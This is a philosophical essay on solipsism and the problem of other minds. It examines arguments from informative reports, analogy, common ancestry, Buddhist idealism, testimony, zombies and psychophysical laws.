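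Müller replies that he needs no selves, only self states and the chances of going from one to another. He treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question that can't be defined in other terms. Suppose a machine copies Alice, then copies each copy, and so on *n* times, leaving 2^*n* people who are all conscious and remember being Alice. The chances tell Alice what to expect, but there is no fact an outsider could check about which of these people she "really" became. Some of them will have had very unlikely experiences and may reject the theory, just as a lottery winner may doubt that winning was unlikely.

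He also points out that physicists use quantum theory successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. But they can repeat an experiment thousands of times and compare the results with the predictions. Müller admits that his theory generally has no such check, and has agreed that he needs to explain its probabilities further. If one successor of Alice's state has a chance of 0.9 and another 0.1, both states exist, both may be conscious, and nothing in either marks it as the one that happened, so it is hard to see what the difference in chance means.

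A solipsist could easily answer McQueen. If there is only one stream of experience, the chances concern what comes next in it, and no other states are left uninhabited because there are no other selves to inhabit them. Müller does not give this answer.

### Boltzmann brains

The second objection concerns a problem within realism. If the universe lasts long enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form a brain, complete with false memories of a life on a planet. In some cosmological models, these Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary ones. If I should consider myself equally likely to be any brain with memories like mine, then I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and the friends and places I remember never existed. The cosmologist Sean Carroll calls this conclusion cognitively unstable, because my reasons for believing it include beliefs about physics that would then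 be false too.

Müller thinks my self state occurs in all of the brains, so it is a mistake to ask which one I am. I am not any particular one of them, just as the number five is not the fingers of my left hand. But I can ask whether my next experiences will be ordinary ones or the sudden heat and disintegration typical of a Boltzmann brain. Müller concludes that ordinary ones are far more probable, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

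A program that outputs my life so far and then static has to specify the change. If that takes 40 extra bits, the program is about a trillion times less probable than the one that simply continues. A locator that searches for Boltzmann brains does no better. If it picks them at random, it will hardly ever find one with my memories. If it searches for exactly my memories, it must contain a full description of them, so it must do everything the ordinary program does before it starts searching.

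McQueen objects that a self state includes unconscious information, so the insect's state can contain signs of the table's edge that the insect has not noticed. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of its chaotic surroundings, for instance in the outer layers of the cortex. The brain's disintegration would then be predictable, and its chance would be high. One could stipulate that self states leave out such signs, but this looks like a rule chosen to get the desired result.

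Müller answers that almost all Boltzmann brains have no such signs. They form by chance, so the state of each brain's conscious and unconscious parts is almost independent of its surroundings. An ordinary brain contains a great deal of information about its planet because it developed there.

This deals with most Boltzmann brains, but the answer relies on counting them, and Müller's theory was supposed to make counting irrelevant. The answer also leaves open how I should estimate my chances when they depend on my whole self state and I have conscious access to only part of it. Müller accepted that his earlier publications had not dealt with this problem properly.

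### Does the world in the program exist?

Müller holds that the worlds in his theorem exist mathematically, as numbers do, and that no actual machine has to run them. He calls them "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". Alice's world is still real enough to hurt her, because if she seems about to hit her head on a brick, she will probably feel pain.

A realist can object that scientists do not usually treat the contents of their best theories this way. At a port where it is always cloudy, the shortest program for the tide records might calculate them from a body circling the Earth about once a month. Most people would conclude that there is a moon. If the shortest program for my experience calculates a cat, the same reasoning suggests that there is a cat.

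The solipsist can reply that scientists who infer a moon already believe in things outside the records. It is also unclear which program to believe. Müller points out that several equally short programs may produce the same output by different calculations, and that any calculation can be described in terms of various machines. A realist should therefore believe only in what the shortest programs have in common. That would presumably include something that behaves like a cat, but might leave open what the cat is ultimately made of.

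The mathematical argument supports none of these attitudes over the others. The theorem concerns only the probability of the next bit, so its proof is the same whether the world in the program is a physical world, a useful fiction or a demon's plan.

### Whether this is solipsism

Müller has described his theory in ways that seem to conflict. In 2019 he wrote of its "solipsistic foundation" and called his method "methodological solipsism", because he starts from one first person and assumes no external world. In 2025 he called the theory "maximally non-solipsistic". He thinks the question "How many agents are there?" has no exact answer, because only self states are fundamental. But in his theory all possible self states exist mathematically, so in a sense all possible minds do.

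Müller's theory is thus closest to pluralist idealism, although its basic items are patterns that need not be mental. It is very simple in its laws, since two postulates replace all the laws of physics, but it posits infinitely many self states, far more individuals than any solipsist accepts and perhaps more than most realists do.

But the proof about Alice and Bob shows only that if the string in Bob's brain has a first person, that person's chances will match what Alice sees. The claim that he has one comes from the first postulate, which assumes that every string has a first person. Alice could accept the bit model for her own string, reject it for all the others, and predict exactly the same experiences. Müller himself says that physics would still make sense if everyone were surrounded by probabilistic zombies, though he finds the idea "truly terrifying".

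He also considers whether a single mind might wander through the self states forever, and doubts that this would mean anything different. If he is right, the solipsist and Müller disagree only in words. If not, Alice needs some reason to think that Bob's string has a first-person perspective as hers does, and the most obvious place to look is in what Bob tells her.

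## Explaining what other people report

Whatever Bob tells Alice reaches her as sounds in her own experience. Russell left testimony out of his argument because the people who give it might be part of his dream. But even a solipsist who treats Bob's words as mere sounds has to explain why those sounds are the way they are.

A report, as I use the word here, is anything another person appears to say, write or signal about the world or their own experience. I learn things from reports that I did not know and can then check. Reports agree with what I perceive and with one another. Some also describe inner states, such as pain or boredom, in the words I use for my own. Someone who believes in a shared world and other minds can easily explain all this by saying that other people perceive the same things as I do, feel much as I do, and say so. A solipsist has to explain it by chance, my own imagination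 or a law of experience.

### News of a bus

In *Our Evidence for the Existence of Other Minds* (1938), the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price argued for other minds from informative reports. Suppose I hear the words "There is the bus". I understand them but cannot see a bus, so for the moment I have only the thought that one is there. Then I turn round and see it. The sounds gave me new information, which I have now confirmed. Because this happens so often, Price took such sounds as evidence of another mind, in this case one that had noticed the bus before I did.

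The argument works only if I understand the words and learn something new from them. If I am already looking at the bus, my own mind could have supplied the remark, as it supplies the conversation in a dream. The speaker's appearance does not matter. Price thought that if the rustling leaves of an oak formed words that gave me new information, I would have evidence that the oak had a mind.

### Ten people and a hidden number

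We can quantify this kind of evidence. Suppose a card with a four-digit number lies behind a screen. Ten people go round the screen one at a time, come back and tell me the number. All ten say 4718. Then I look at the card myself and see 4718.

Suppose ten people all report the same four-digit number, and it matches the number on a card. There are 10,000 four-digit numbers, counting 0000. If the reports are random, the probability that the other nine people match the first is 1 in 10,000^9, or 1 in 10^36, and the probability that all ten also match the card is 1 in 10^40. If instead each person reads the card and reports it correctly 99 times out of 100, the probability of ten correct reports is 0.99^10, or about 0.9. The result is therefore about 9 × 10^39 times more probable if people read the card than if they spoke at random.

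My own imagination explains the reports better than chance does, but not well enough. When people describe something I am looking at, a solipsist can say that my mind copies what I see into their apparent speech. But I heard these reports before I had seen the number, so my mind had nothing to copy. My imagination might have made up 4718 for the first speaker and then had the other nine repeat it. This would explain why the speakers agree, but the probability that their number would match the card by coincidence is still 1 in 10,000. If I repeat the test with nine more cards and the reports are right every time, the probability of matching all ten cards by coincidence is again 1 in 10^40.

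The solipsist can reverse the copying and say that I see 4718 on the card because I have just heard it. That reply is harder to believe in a case involving arithmetic. Suppose I write "67 × 83" and show it to Bob, who says "5561" before I have begun to work it out. I then do the multiplication and get the same answer. My imagination might change what I seem to see on a card, but it cannot change the product of 67 and 83. As with Schwitzgebel's prime numbers, a wide solipsist can say that an unconscious part of my mind did the multiplication first. A radical solipsist recognises no such part and can appeal only to a law of experience.

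The law might be that what people seem to say about things I have not yet seen matches what I see when I look. Anyone who accepts this law expects ten correct reports as confidently as a realist does, so the reports favour realism only if the law was less probable to begins with. But the law is less simple than it looks. Suppose the card lies flat on a table, with five people on my side of it and five opposite. The people on my side say 6890, and the people opposite say 0689. Both groups are right, because 6890 reads as 0689 upside down. One person then leans back, takes off her glasses and says she can no longer make out the digits.

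The simple law gets six of these reports wrong. To get them right, the solipsist has to say that each report matches what I would see if my eyes were where the speaker's seem to be and worked as well as the speaker's seem to. The solipsist must work out the view from each chair and then add that nobody sees it. Deutsch raised the same objection about the dream-rock, but it is harder to dismiss here because the calculation has to include ten other points of view.

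Informative reports are strong evidence against radical solipsism, because they suggest that something picks up information in places where I am not. They are much weaker evidence against solipsism about minds, because a point of view need not involve any experience. Ten cameras connected to loudspeakers could have reported 6890 and 0689 just as reliably, and a pocket calculator could have multiplied 67 by 83. Someone who shares Price's view can answer that a loudspeaker says "six" only because somebody gave the word its meaning and built the machine to use it. Even so, understanding a number is different from feeling a pain, and for evidence of feeling we have to turn to what people say about their feelings.

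### The same words for pain

Sometimes I can check a report about inner experience against my own. A friend tells me that any word turns into meaningless noise if I say it aloud thirty times. I have never tried this, so I try it with "spoon", and the friend is right. If the friend is a person who has had the experience, that would explain how they could tell me about it. Chance is a poor explanation, since the friend might equally have said that the word would seem to get louder or would make me sleepy. If solipsism were true, my imagination would have had to invent a remark that was true of me before I had found out that it was.

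A law of experience could state that what people seem to report about their inner lives also holds for mine, once I put myself in their position. But some exceptions depend on the speaker. A colour-blind friend says that two jumpers look the same, but to me one is red and the other green. If I learn what is unusual about his eyes, I can predict which other pairs of jumpers he will confuse. A realist explains this by saying that his eyes affect what he sees, whereas the solipsist has to add a special rule about what he says.

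I cannot check most of what people report about their own experiences. If Bob hits his thumb with a hammer and says "It hurts", I can see the bruise but I cannot feel the pain. I can still argue from parsimony that he is in pain. When I hit my own thumb, the pain explains why I say "It hurts", hold the thumb under the cold tap and take more care with the next nail. Bob has a body like mine, and he says and does the same things. If he is in pain too, one explanation covers both of us. If he is not, I need another explanation for what he says and does, and I also need to explain why two such similar bodies work so differently.

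The argument appeals to the simplicity of laws, and the solipsist has a weaker objection to it than in the dispute about matter. An unseen cat would be a new kind of thing to add to my experiences, whereas Bob's pain is only another instance of a kind I already accept. Lewis saw no presumption in favour of theories that posit fewer things of the same kind.

### Mill and the single case

The best-known version of this reasoning is the argument from analogy, which Mill gave in his book on Hamilton. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was answering the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who had charged that anyone who starts from the contents of their own mind, as Descartes did, will end up a solipsist. Mill replied that we know some things directly and can infer others from them. Other people have bodies like mine, and I know from my own case that a body is a precondition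 of feelings. They also behave in ways that I know, again from my own case, are caused by feelings. I therefore infer that they have feelings too.

Critics objected that Mill generalises from one case. If I open one of a billion boxes and find a beetle in it, I have little reason to expect a beetle in every box. A. J. Ayer, a twentieth-century empiricist, answered that I have observed the link between feeling and behaviour countless times in many different circumstances. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, finds this unconvincing because all those observations come from my own mind. He compares this to drawing thousands of times from one urn to learn what is in another.

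A second objection is that I can never check the conclusion. If I infer that there is a fox in the shed, I can open the door and look, but I cannot observe Bob's mind. Telepathy would not help, because any pain I felt would be mine, so Ayer thought it no better in this respect than the telephone. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson defended Mill in 1972 by suggesting that the lack of a check may not matter, because nobody can refute the conclusion either. That seems too generous, since nobody can refute the claim that Bob feels nothing either. The stronger reply is that we accept many conclusions about the past that nobody can ever check by observation, although Hyslop and Jackson point out that in those cases a check is at least logically possible.

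Hyslop also points out that the argument should not rest on the principle that like effects have like causes. Pain causes my cry, but Bob's similar cry might have a purely physical cause, just as a street may be wet because of rain or because of a burst pipe. Hyslop relies instead on the principle that like causes have like effects. I find that physical states of my body cause my pains, and Bob's body is in similar physical states, so these should cause similar pains in him. Hyslop considers it a strength that the argument relies on my own case, because I could not otherwise know that such states cause feelings at all.

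Hyslop's version is a serious challenge to a solipsist about minds, who accepts that Bob has a body and that nature is uniform. It does not affect a radical solipsist, who thinks there are no bodies. Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, rejected the argument's first step, the claim that I can learn what pain is from my own case, because he thought this would require a private language. If Malcolm is right, someone who starts where Mill does cannot even form the idea of another mind, let alone know whether other minds exist.

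### Minds as hidden causes

Robert Pargetter proposed in 1984 that we should drop the analogy and argue as physicists do about electrons. We observe what people do, and the best explanation is that inner mental states cause it. He considered three rival explanations and found them all implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that I am unique in having mental states that cause my behaviour, and that other people have mental states entirely different in nature from mine.

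On the puppet theory, God must have a plan for Bob's every wince, and that plan amounts to a complete account of what Bob would do if he had feelings. If I am unique, everyone else needs a second explanation, as in the economy argument. The third rival is harder to dismiss, but it does not help a solipsist because it allows that other people have minds.

Pargetter's argument does not rely on a resemblance to my own case, so it also covers animals and people who behave or feel very differently from me. It would cover Price's talking oak too. David Chalmers, though he takes doubts about consciousness very seriously, wrote in 1996 that an argument of this kind is probably as good a solution as we are going to get.

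Andrew Melnyk objected to the comparison with electrons in 1994. Physicists can infer electrons from their effects without having encountered one before, but he thought that people's outward behaviour was not enough evidence for a mind unless I also draw on what I know from my own case. An investigator who had never felt anything might well conclude that a hammer blow puts Bob into an inner state that makes him cry out and avoid hammers, but nothing in the evidence would suggest that being in this state feels like anything. I rely on my own experience to conclude that it does.

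If Melnyk is right, inference to the best explanation still faces the objection about the single case. It establishes that something inside Bob plays the role that pain plays in me, but we still need the analogy to say what that something is like. Melnyk concluded that a full answer to the problem of other minds would probably have to combine several approaches.

### What common ancestry adds

Sober asks when a single case is good evidence. If I notice that thirst usually makes me drink water, I can sensibly suppose that thirst makes other people drink too. If a craving for spicy food makes me walk down State Street at lunchtime, it is silly to suppose that everyone else on the street has the same craving. Both inferences rest on one case, so sample size cannot explain the difference between them.

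He borrows his answer from the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in the 1960s that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only given some background assumptions. Even a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose I know I am in one of two places, each with a million birds of other kinds. One also has a hundred ravens, all black, and the other has a thousand black ravens and one white one. If I pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, I am probably in the place with the white raven.

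Sober applies the same lesson to his urns. Suppose every barrel contains balls of only one colour. If someone fills two urns from the same barrel, one green ball from the first shows that all the balls in the second are green. If someone fills them independently, even a thousand green balls from the first would be no evidence about the second. Likewise, my mental states are evidence about Bob's only if the two are correlated, which they will be if they have a common cause.

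Shared ancestry is one kind of common cause. Biologists often work out how species are related by choosing the family tree that requires the fewest changes. Sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles do not. If their common ancestor had no wings, a tree that groups sparrows with robins requires wings to evolve only once, while a tree that puts robins closer to crocodiles requires at least two changes.

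The primatologist Frans de Waal used this principle to argue that when closely related species behave alike, we should suppose that they have similar minds. Suppose that Bob and I both cry out and pull away from injury, and that this behaviour can result either from pain or from some other inner mechanism. Suppose too that a distant ancestor of ours had neither the behaviour nor either mechanism. If pain causes the behaviour in both of us, one change is enough, because pain could have evolved once and been passed down to us both. If pain causes mine and the other mechanism causes Bob's, at least two changes must have occurred. The "second explanation" in the economy argument is then a second evolutionary change, which we can count.

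Sober does not value parsimony for its own sake, and justifies the argument by likelihoods. He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no change is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently after they separate. It follows that

P(I have pain | Bob has pain) > P(I have pain | Bob has the other mechanism)

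and so my own pain is evidence for Bob's. Suppose, for illustration, that these two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. If I had thought it as likely as not that Bob feels pain, I should now think it 75 per cent probable. Sober's argument does not supply such figures. It shows that my case raises the probability, but not by how much or whether the result is above one half.

The argument also requires the behaviour to be homologous, meaning that both parties inherited it from a common ancestor. "Slave-making" ants and human slave-owners, for example, did not inherit the practice from a shared ancestor, so there is no reason to credit the ants with human motives. We must also not know of any relevant difference between Bob's nervous system and mine. If we do, both hypotheses require two changes, and parsimony favours neither.

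People don't inherit the words "It hurts", but Sober allows for other common causes, such as learning. Students of the same teacher resemble each other, and two people who learned when to say "It hurts" in similar circumstances may say it about similar things. For beings from another planet that share no ancestors with us, Sober speculates that the inference from my own case has no justification at all, and he thinks the same is arguably true of computers. He would judge such beings by their behaviour alone, as Pargetter does with everyone. Price would have accepted the oak's informative remarks as evidence of a mind like his own, but Sober would want to know what connects the oak's insides with ours.

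A sceptic can ask how I know that feelings run in families before I know who has any. Sober admits that I may need tentative opinions about other people's mental states to judge this. He thinks this is acceptable because he asks only whether my own case should add to what I already believe about other people. That is a reasonable question for a psychologist, but a solipsist about minds believes that other people have no feelings, and so can reject the assumption that pain is inherited while accepting everything biologists say about how bodily traits are inherited. Sober also compares only mechanisms within the body. He does not consider whether a zombie, a physical duplicate of my body, could have the same inner mechanism as I do and feel nothing.

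### An idealist's proof of other minds

Sober's whole argument presupposes bodies and ancestors. An idealist believes in neither, and so may seem to have no grounds for believing in other minds. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, gives two reasons to think that idealism leads to solipsism. First, if everything is mental, it is hard to see why two people agree about the tree in front of them, unless one of them is only an idea in the other's mind. Second, idealists usually reject matter because they can explain experience without it, and the same principle seems to require them to reject other minds, which nobody has ever perceived.

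The Irish philosopher George Berkeley tried to avoid this in 1710. He argued that some other mind must cause what he saw when he opened his eyes, because he could not choose it, and he concluded from its steadiness and order that this mind was God. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that if God is enough to cause all my experiences of my wife and child, I have no reason to believe that they have minds of their own. Berkeley relied on God's goodness to rule out such a deception. Henkel replies that orderly experience does not show that its author is good, since a torturer also has to keep the victim alive and lucid, and could add to the suffering by inventing loved ones who seem to be in pain. Berkeley's argument may therefore give him reason to believe in God but not in other people.

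Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of the sixth or seventh century, wrote a treatise called *Proof of the Existence of Other Streams of Consciousness*. In *Ratnakīrti and the Extent of Inner Space*, Kachru calls him the first philosopher in any tradition to explicitly recognise that solipsism threatens knowledge. Dharmakīrti belonged to the Yogācāra school, which held that only consciousness exists. One of his reasons for this view was that nobody ever finds blue without an awareness of blue, so the two are not distinct.

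His proof of other minds runs as follows:

1. I experience speech and purposeful movement.
2. Such actions come from consciousness, as I know from the fact that my own follow my intentions and do not occur without them.
3. Some of the speech and movement I experience follows no intention of mine. If I had intended it, I would have been aware of doing so.
4. It therefore comes from the intention of another consciousness.

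Dharmakīrti argued that a realist is no better placed than an idealist to infer other minds. If a man waves in an empty street, nobody learns anything from his gesture, because nobody experiences it. Both sides therefore reason from their experience of the gesture to the mind behind it, and the inference is the same whether or not there is also a physical arm.

To explain why people agree about what they perceive, he gave the example of two people with the same eye disease who both see two moons. There is no second moon, so agreement requires only similar causes in the people who agree, not a common object. A critic can object that there is at least one moon. The hidden number is also harder to explain. Similar eyes might explain why ten people all see double, but not why all ten say 4718 rather than 4719. An idealist has to suppose that something in the history of all ten streams fixed this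 number. That may be possible without matter, but whatever fixed the number then explains the agreement as the card would.

The obvious objection to the third step is that people in dreams speak without my intending it, although nobody but me is involved. Dharmakīrti answered that realists face the same objection, and that an inference is valid if acting on it succeeds. Treating the others as people works within the dream, so the inference is valid there, but it would be a mistake to keep looking for them after waking up. On one reading of a difficult passage, he also held that people in dreams depend indirectly on people I met earlier while awake.

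He also tested inferences by their results in everyday cases. If I try to talk with a parrot, I soon discover that it does not understand what it says. Its words still come from the mind of the person it learned them from, just as a stone in flight may owe its movement to the person who threw it.

This defence shows that believing in other people works. A solipsist can agree, because following the law that my experience goes as if there were other people would lead me to act in the same way. A solipsist can also deny that every experience of purposeful movement must come from an intention. Henkel explains that Dharmakīrti did not need to defend this step at length because he was an idealist who believed that everything has a cause, so everything had to come from some consciousness. A radical solipsist who accepts uncaused experiences can say that experiences of purposeful movement are among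 them. A wide solipsist can say that I intended Bob's words unconsciously.

Scholars disagree about whether the proof is an argument from analogy. Mahanta, in *Can a Vijñānavādi Consistently Admit the Existence of Other Mind?*, reads it that way, with my own actions as the model for everyone else's. Henkel reads it as an argument by remainder: all purposeful actions come from consciousness, some do not come from mine, and so those come from another. His reading avoids the objection about the single case only if I have support beyond my own case for the claim that all purposeful actions come from consciousness. The idealist finds that support in the doctrine that everything comes from consciousness. Without that doctrine, I have only my own actions to support the claim, because they are the only ones I have traced to an intention.

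### Ratnakīrti's reply

Ratnakīrti, who taught at the monastery of Vikramaśīla in the early eleventh century, made this point in a short work against other minds. People infer fire from smoke because they have seen fires produce smoke. In Mahanta's account, Ratnakīrti drew a dilemma from such cases. If I could perceive Bob's intention, I should have perceived it by now, and I have not. If I could never perceive it, I can never have observed it causing anything, so I have no basis for inferring it.

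An opponent might say that I have observed intention in general, because I have observed my own. Ratnakīrti answered that the word "fire" covers both the fire in a kitchen and the "fire" of digestion, but nobody infers from kitchen smoke that digestion produces smoke too. Bob's ability to perceive his own intention doesn't help either, because a yogi's supposed ability to see goblins did not make goblins perceptible to anyone else. Ratnakīrti was raising the objection about the single case some eight centuries before Mill.

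Ratnakīrti also used Dharmakīrti's argument about blue against him. If blue is not distinct from my awareness of it, then Bob's anger is not distinct from my idea of his anger, and a claim about his mind is a claim about mine. To find that two things differ, I have to be aware of both, as when I see that blue is not red. I am never aware of any mind besides my own, so I can never find that another mind differs from mine. Ratnakīrti concluded that other minds, like a rabbit's horn, do not exist.

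The argument has little force against a realist, who never accepted that things are identical to my awareness of them and can add that failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. It works much better against Dharmakīrti, who had used the same reasoning to argue that matter does not exist. But it may also threaten Ratnakīrti's own position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, it is reasonably certain that he regarded awareness as part of a chain of causes and effects, and he needed such a chain to explain how someone could progress towards liberation. My present awareness contains neither yesterday's awareness nor Bob's. If earlier and later moments can exist outside my present awareness, Ratnakīrti needs a further reason to deny that Bob's awareness can.

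Ratnakīrti's solipsism was also unusual. He held that there is ultimately only one awareness, but not that it belonged to him rather than to someone else, because distinguishing one person from another is part of the mistake that unenlightened beings make. He allowed people to go on believing in other minds in everyday life. Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, concludes that Dharmakīrti asked how we know that there are other minds, while Ratnakīrti asked how we can even conceive of them. If so, Ratnakīrti's objection belongs with Malcolm's, and more evidence about what people say could not answer it.

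### Taking someone's word for it

The arguments so far all treat reports as evidence from which I have to infer a mind, but hardly anyone learns about other people this way. If Bob says that his knee aches, I simply believe him, as I would if he told me the time. Anil Gomes suggested in 2015 that testimony may be a basic source of knowledge of other minds, so that I can learn what Bob feels from his word even if I have no other way of knowing it. This seems true to life, especially for details that behaviour would never reveal, such as the ache reminding Bob of a school football match.

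The difficulty is that I have to recognise Bob's words as testimony. A recorded announcement at a railway station, "I am sorry for the delay", sounds like an apology, but nobody there is sorry. To treat the sounds Bob makes as testimony, I must accept that he is telling me something, and therefore that he has a mind. I could then learn about the contents of his mind from his testimony, but testimony could not be how I know that he has one.

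A defender of testimony can reply that this demands too much. I learn things by looking without first proving that my eyes work, and I may be able to learn things by listening without first proving that there is a speaker. Reid took a similar view in 1785. He held that we rely without proof on the principles that our fellow human beings have life and intelligence, and that certain looks, tones of voice and gestures indicate certain thoughts. A child takes its nurse to have a mind without treating this as a probable hypothesis. On this view, I recognise in a single step that Bob has a mind and that his words are testimony.

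This is a plausible account of how people who have no doubts come to know about each other. It is less helpful to someone wondering whether there are any speakers, because that person is asking whether the step is a mistake. Fred Dretske accepted a similar limit in his account of how we see what other people feel. He held that Tom's wife can see that Tom is angry if, in those conditions, he would not look angry to her unless he was. But he thought that she presupposes that Tom is a thinking, feeling being, and cannot know it in this way. If testimony works the same way, I can know from Bob's word that his knee aches and not his hip, as long as I already take him to be someone who can feel pain.

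## Explanations of reports that leave out other people's experiences

If Bob says that his knee aches, a doctor could in principle explain his words without mentioning an ache. Fluid presses on nerve endings in the joint, signals travel up the spinal cord, activity spreads through his brain, and the muscles of his chest, throat and tongue produce the sound. Likewise, Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television she learns how light from the sky acts on the retina and eventually makes someone's vocal cords contract to produce the sentence "The sky is blue", and her explanation doesn't refer to what blue looks like.

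If the doctor's explanation is complete, the ache adds nothing to it, and by Ockham's principle I should leave it out. The result is solipsism about minds. Anyone who used parsimony to argue for a physical world seems to have to give up belief in everyone else's feelings on the same grounds.

Interactionists deny that the physical explanation is complete, because they think experiences act on the brain. On their view, a purely physical account of Bob's words would leave out one of the causes, his ache. Finding a gap in the physical explanation would be good evidence of some further cause, though a solipsist could still ask why that cause has to be a feeling. But nobody has found such a gap, and it would be rash to rest the case for other minds on a future discovery in neuroscience.

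### Bob's zombie twin

Zombies, physical duplicates of people without consciousness, make the rival explanation precise. As List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, points out, no outside observer could tell them from us. Bob's zombie twin has the same swollen joint, the same brain and the same history, and says "My knee aches" at the same moment. It also insists that it is not a zombie. (The probabilistic zombies that McQueen and Müller discuss are different, since those may be conscious.)

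Bob's words are therefore equally probable whether or not he is a zombie. If I start out 70 per cent confident that he has experiences, I should still be 70 per cent confident after a lifetime of conversation with him. The same goes for the ten people who reported the hidden number. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, accepts that no experience could refute the hypothesis that other people are zombies.

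Philosophers mostly use zombies to argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something more than the physical facts. Jackson calls this the modal argument. It starts from the claim that a sceptic about other minds makes no mistake in deductive logic, because no amount of physical information about another person entails that they feel anything. Jackson considers the argument a weak way to persuade people, since some sincerely deny that zombies are possible.

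A solipsist about minds has to claim that every other living human body actually lacks experiences, which is much stronger than claiming that zombies are possible. Since reports can't show whether this is true, the solipsist has to rely on simplicity.

### If the ache is something in the brain

Some philosophers think the doctor's explanation already includes the ache under another description. According to the identity theory, being in pain is being in a certain kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O. According to functionalism, it is being in an inner state with a certain role: injury causes it, and it causes wincing, complaints and a reluctance to climb stairs. On either view, it would be a mistake to accept the brain state but drop the ache as surplus.

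On these views, entity simplicity counts against the solipsist about minds, who believes in a physical world plus one stream of experience. An identity theorist needs only the physical world. J. J. C. Smart defended the identity theory in 1959 mainly by appeal to Ockham's razor. So someone who wants as few kinds of thing as possible should first deny that their own experiences are anything over and above their brain. But then Bob has experiences too, because his brain is in states of the same kind.

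The solipsist might accept that pain is identical to a kind of brain activity, but hold that this kind occurs only in brains wired exactly as mine is. No two brains have the same wiring, so Bob would lack pain because he differs from me physically, without having to be a zombie. But my own brain has changed a great deal since I was six, and a stubbed toe hurt then too. The kind would have to include activity in my brain at six, at forty and after a night without sleep, while excluding activity in everyone else's. It is hard to think of any other kind in biology with boundaries like that.

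The weak point in this reply is its identity claim. When Mary leaves her room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like, although she already knew every physical fact about seeing red. Jackson concluded in 1982 that physical information leaves out some features of experiences, which he called qualia. He counted facts about the roles of inner states as physical information, so his argument also applies to functionalism. If he was right, the doctor has explained Bob's words without mentioning how his knee feels.

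### A law with an exception

If experiences are distinct from brain states, a psychophysical law has to connect them. Solipsists about minds need such a law too, because a blow to my thumb regularly hurts. Let B be a state of the brain and E the kind of experience that accompanies it in my case. Let N be a description that fits only me, such as my time and place of birth.

| | Ordinary view | Solipsism about minds |
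|---|---|---|
| Psychophysical law | Whenever a brain is in state B, an experience of kind E occurs | Whenever a brain is in state B, and that brain is N's, an experience of kind E occurs |
| Clauses in the law | 2 | 3 |
| What I must add to predict my own experiences | I am N | Nothing |
| Total number of clauses | 3 | 3 |

The solipsist can't replace "N's" with "mine". On this view, a brain is mine because my experiences accompany it, and there are no other experiences. The law would then amount to the claim that experiences occur in the brain where experiences occur.

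If we compare only the laws, the general one is shorter. Hutter estimates that the exception adds 33 bits, which would make the solipsist's law about 8.6 billion times less probable than the general one.

My own evidence also gives me no reason to add the clause about N. Every link I have observed between a brain and an experience involved N's brain, but a law that does not mention N fits them all. If I had only ever boiled water in my own kitchen, I would not conclude that water boils nowhere else. A condition that never varied in my observations can still matter. Someone who has only boiled water at sea level may not know that its boiling point depends on air pressure. But every kitchen has air pressure, and water follows the same law at every pressure. If experience depends on some condition I haven't noticed, other people's brains could meet it too, and I know of nothing unusual about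 mine.

### Whether the exception is free

The solipsist can answer that the ordinary view also has to single me out. Conitzer (2020) compares being a particular person to looking into a simulated world through a virtual reality headset. The simulation must have code for the physics of that world and further code that determines whose view appears in the headset. List makes a similar point with an example from Lewis, in which two gods know everything that is true of their world, but neither knows which of the two he is.

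The general law and the physical facts therefore imply what everyone experiences, but I can't predict what I will experience until I add that I am N. The solipsist's law allows only one stream of experience, which has to be mine, so I don't need to add anything. Both views use three clauses. The ordinary view needs 33 bits to pick me out from everyone else, and the solipsist's law needs the same 33 bits to state its exception, so the ordinary view loses its advantage of 8.6 billion to one.

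This reply succeeds if the task is to find the shortest description of my own stream of experience. But a solipsist about minds believes in galaxies and other people's internal organs, and so already wants a theory that describes more than that stream. In a theory of the world, the clause that says which person I am does not make the description more complicated, just as visitors who find their own position on a street map do not make the map more complicated. The clause that says only one person has experiences does add a further claim about the world, as a map would if it showed only one house as inhabited.

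Apart from its length, the general law also has the advantage of applying to everything of a kind. The laws of physics, which the solipsist about minds accepts, do not name individual people, and neither do scientific theories of consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness occurs in any brain whose cells fire together in certain patterns, and Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ascribes it to any physical system that is a local maximum of a particular measure of integrated information. List treats a theory of this sort as a rule about which perspectives can exist in a given physical world. The solipsist's rule would permit only one perspective in a world with billions of similar brains. List thinks symmetry makes it implausible that I am the only conscious being.

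Symmetry is a good reason to prefer the general law, though it involves extrapolating from physical laws, which we know treat like cases alike, to psychophysical laws. Nobody has yet established a psychophysical law in enough detail to check whether it does the same.

### Experiences that cause nothing

Epiphenomenalists accept that the doctor's explanation is complete and that Bob's ache is real. They hold that brain processes cause experiences, but that experiences have no physical effects. In 1982 Jackson defended a limited version, claiming only that qualia, such as the painfulness of a pain, may have no effect on the physical world. He left open whether they affect other mental states. If epiphenomenalists are right, Bob's ache doesn't cause him to say that his knee aches, and my aches don't cause my reports of them either.

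Jackson argues that pain may not cause people to cry out, though it seems obvious that it does. He compares this to a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist swings across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. One image seems to cause the other, but the film and the projector cause both. A process in the brain might likewise cause both the pain and the cry. Jackson also denies that qualia must have helped our ancestors survive. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but the bear could not have a warm coat without a heavy one. Qualia might similarly be a by-product of useful brain processes.

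Epiphenomenalism undermines some of the arguments for other minds, because it holds that pain doesn't cause behaviour. If it is true, Pargetter can't say that Bob's pain is the best explanation of his behaviour, and I can't argue that pain explains both Bob's cry and mine. Man Friday's footprint was evidence of Man Friday because his foot made it, but an epiphenomenalist can't treat Bob's cry as evidence of pain in the same way.

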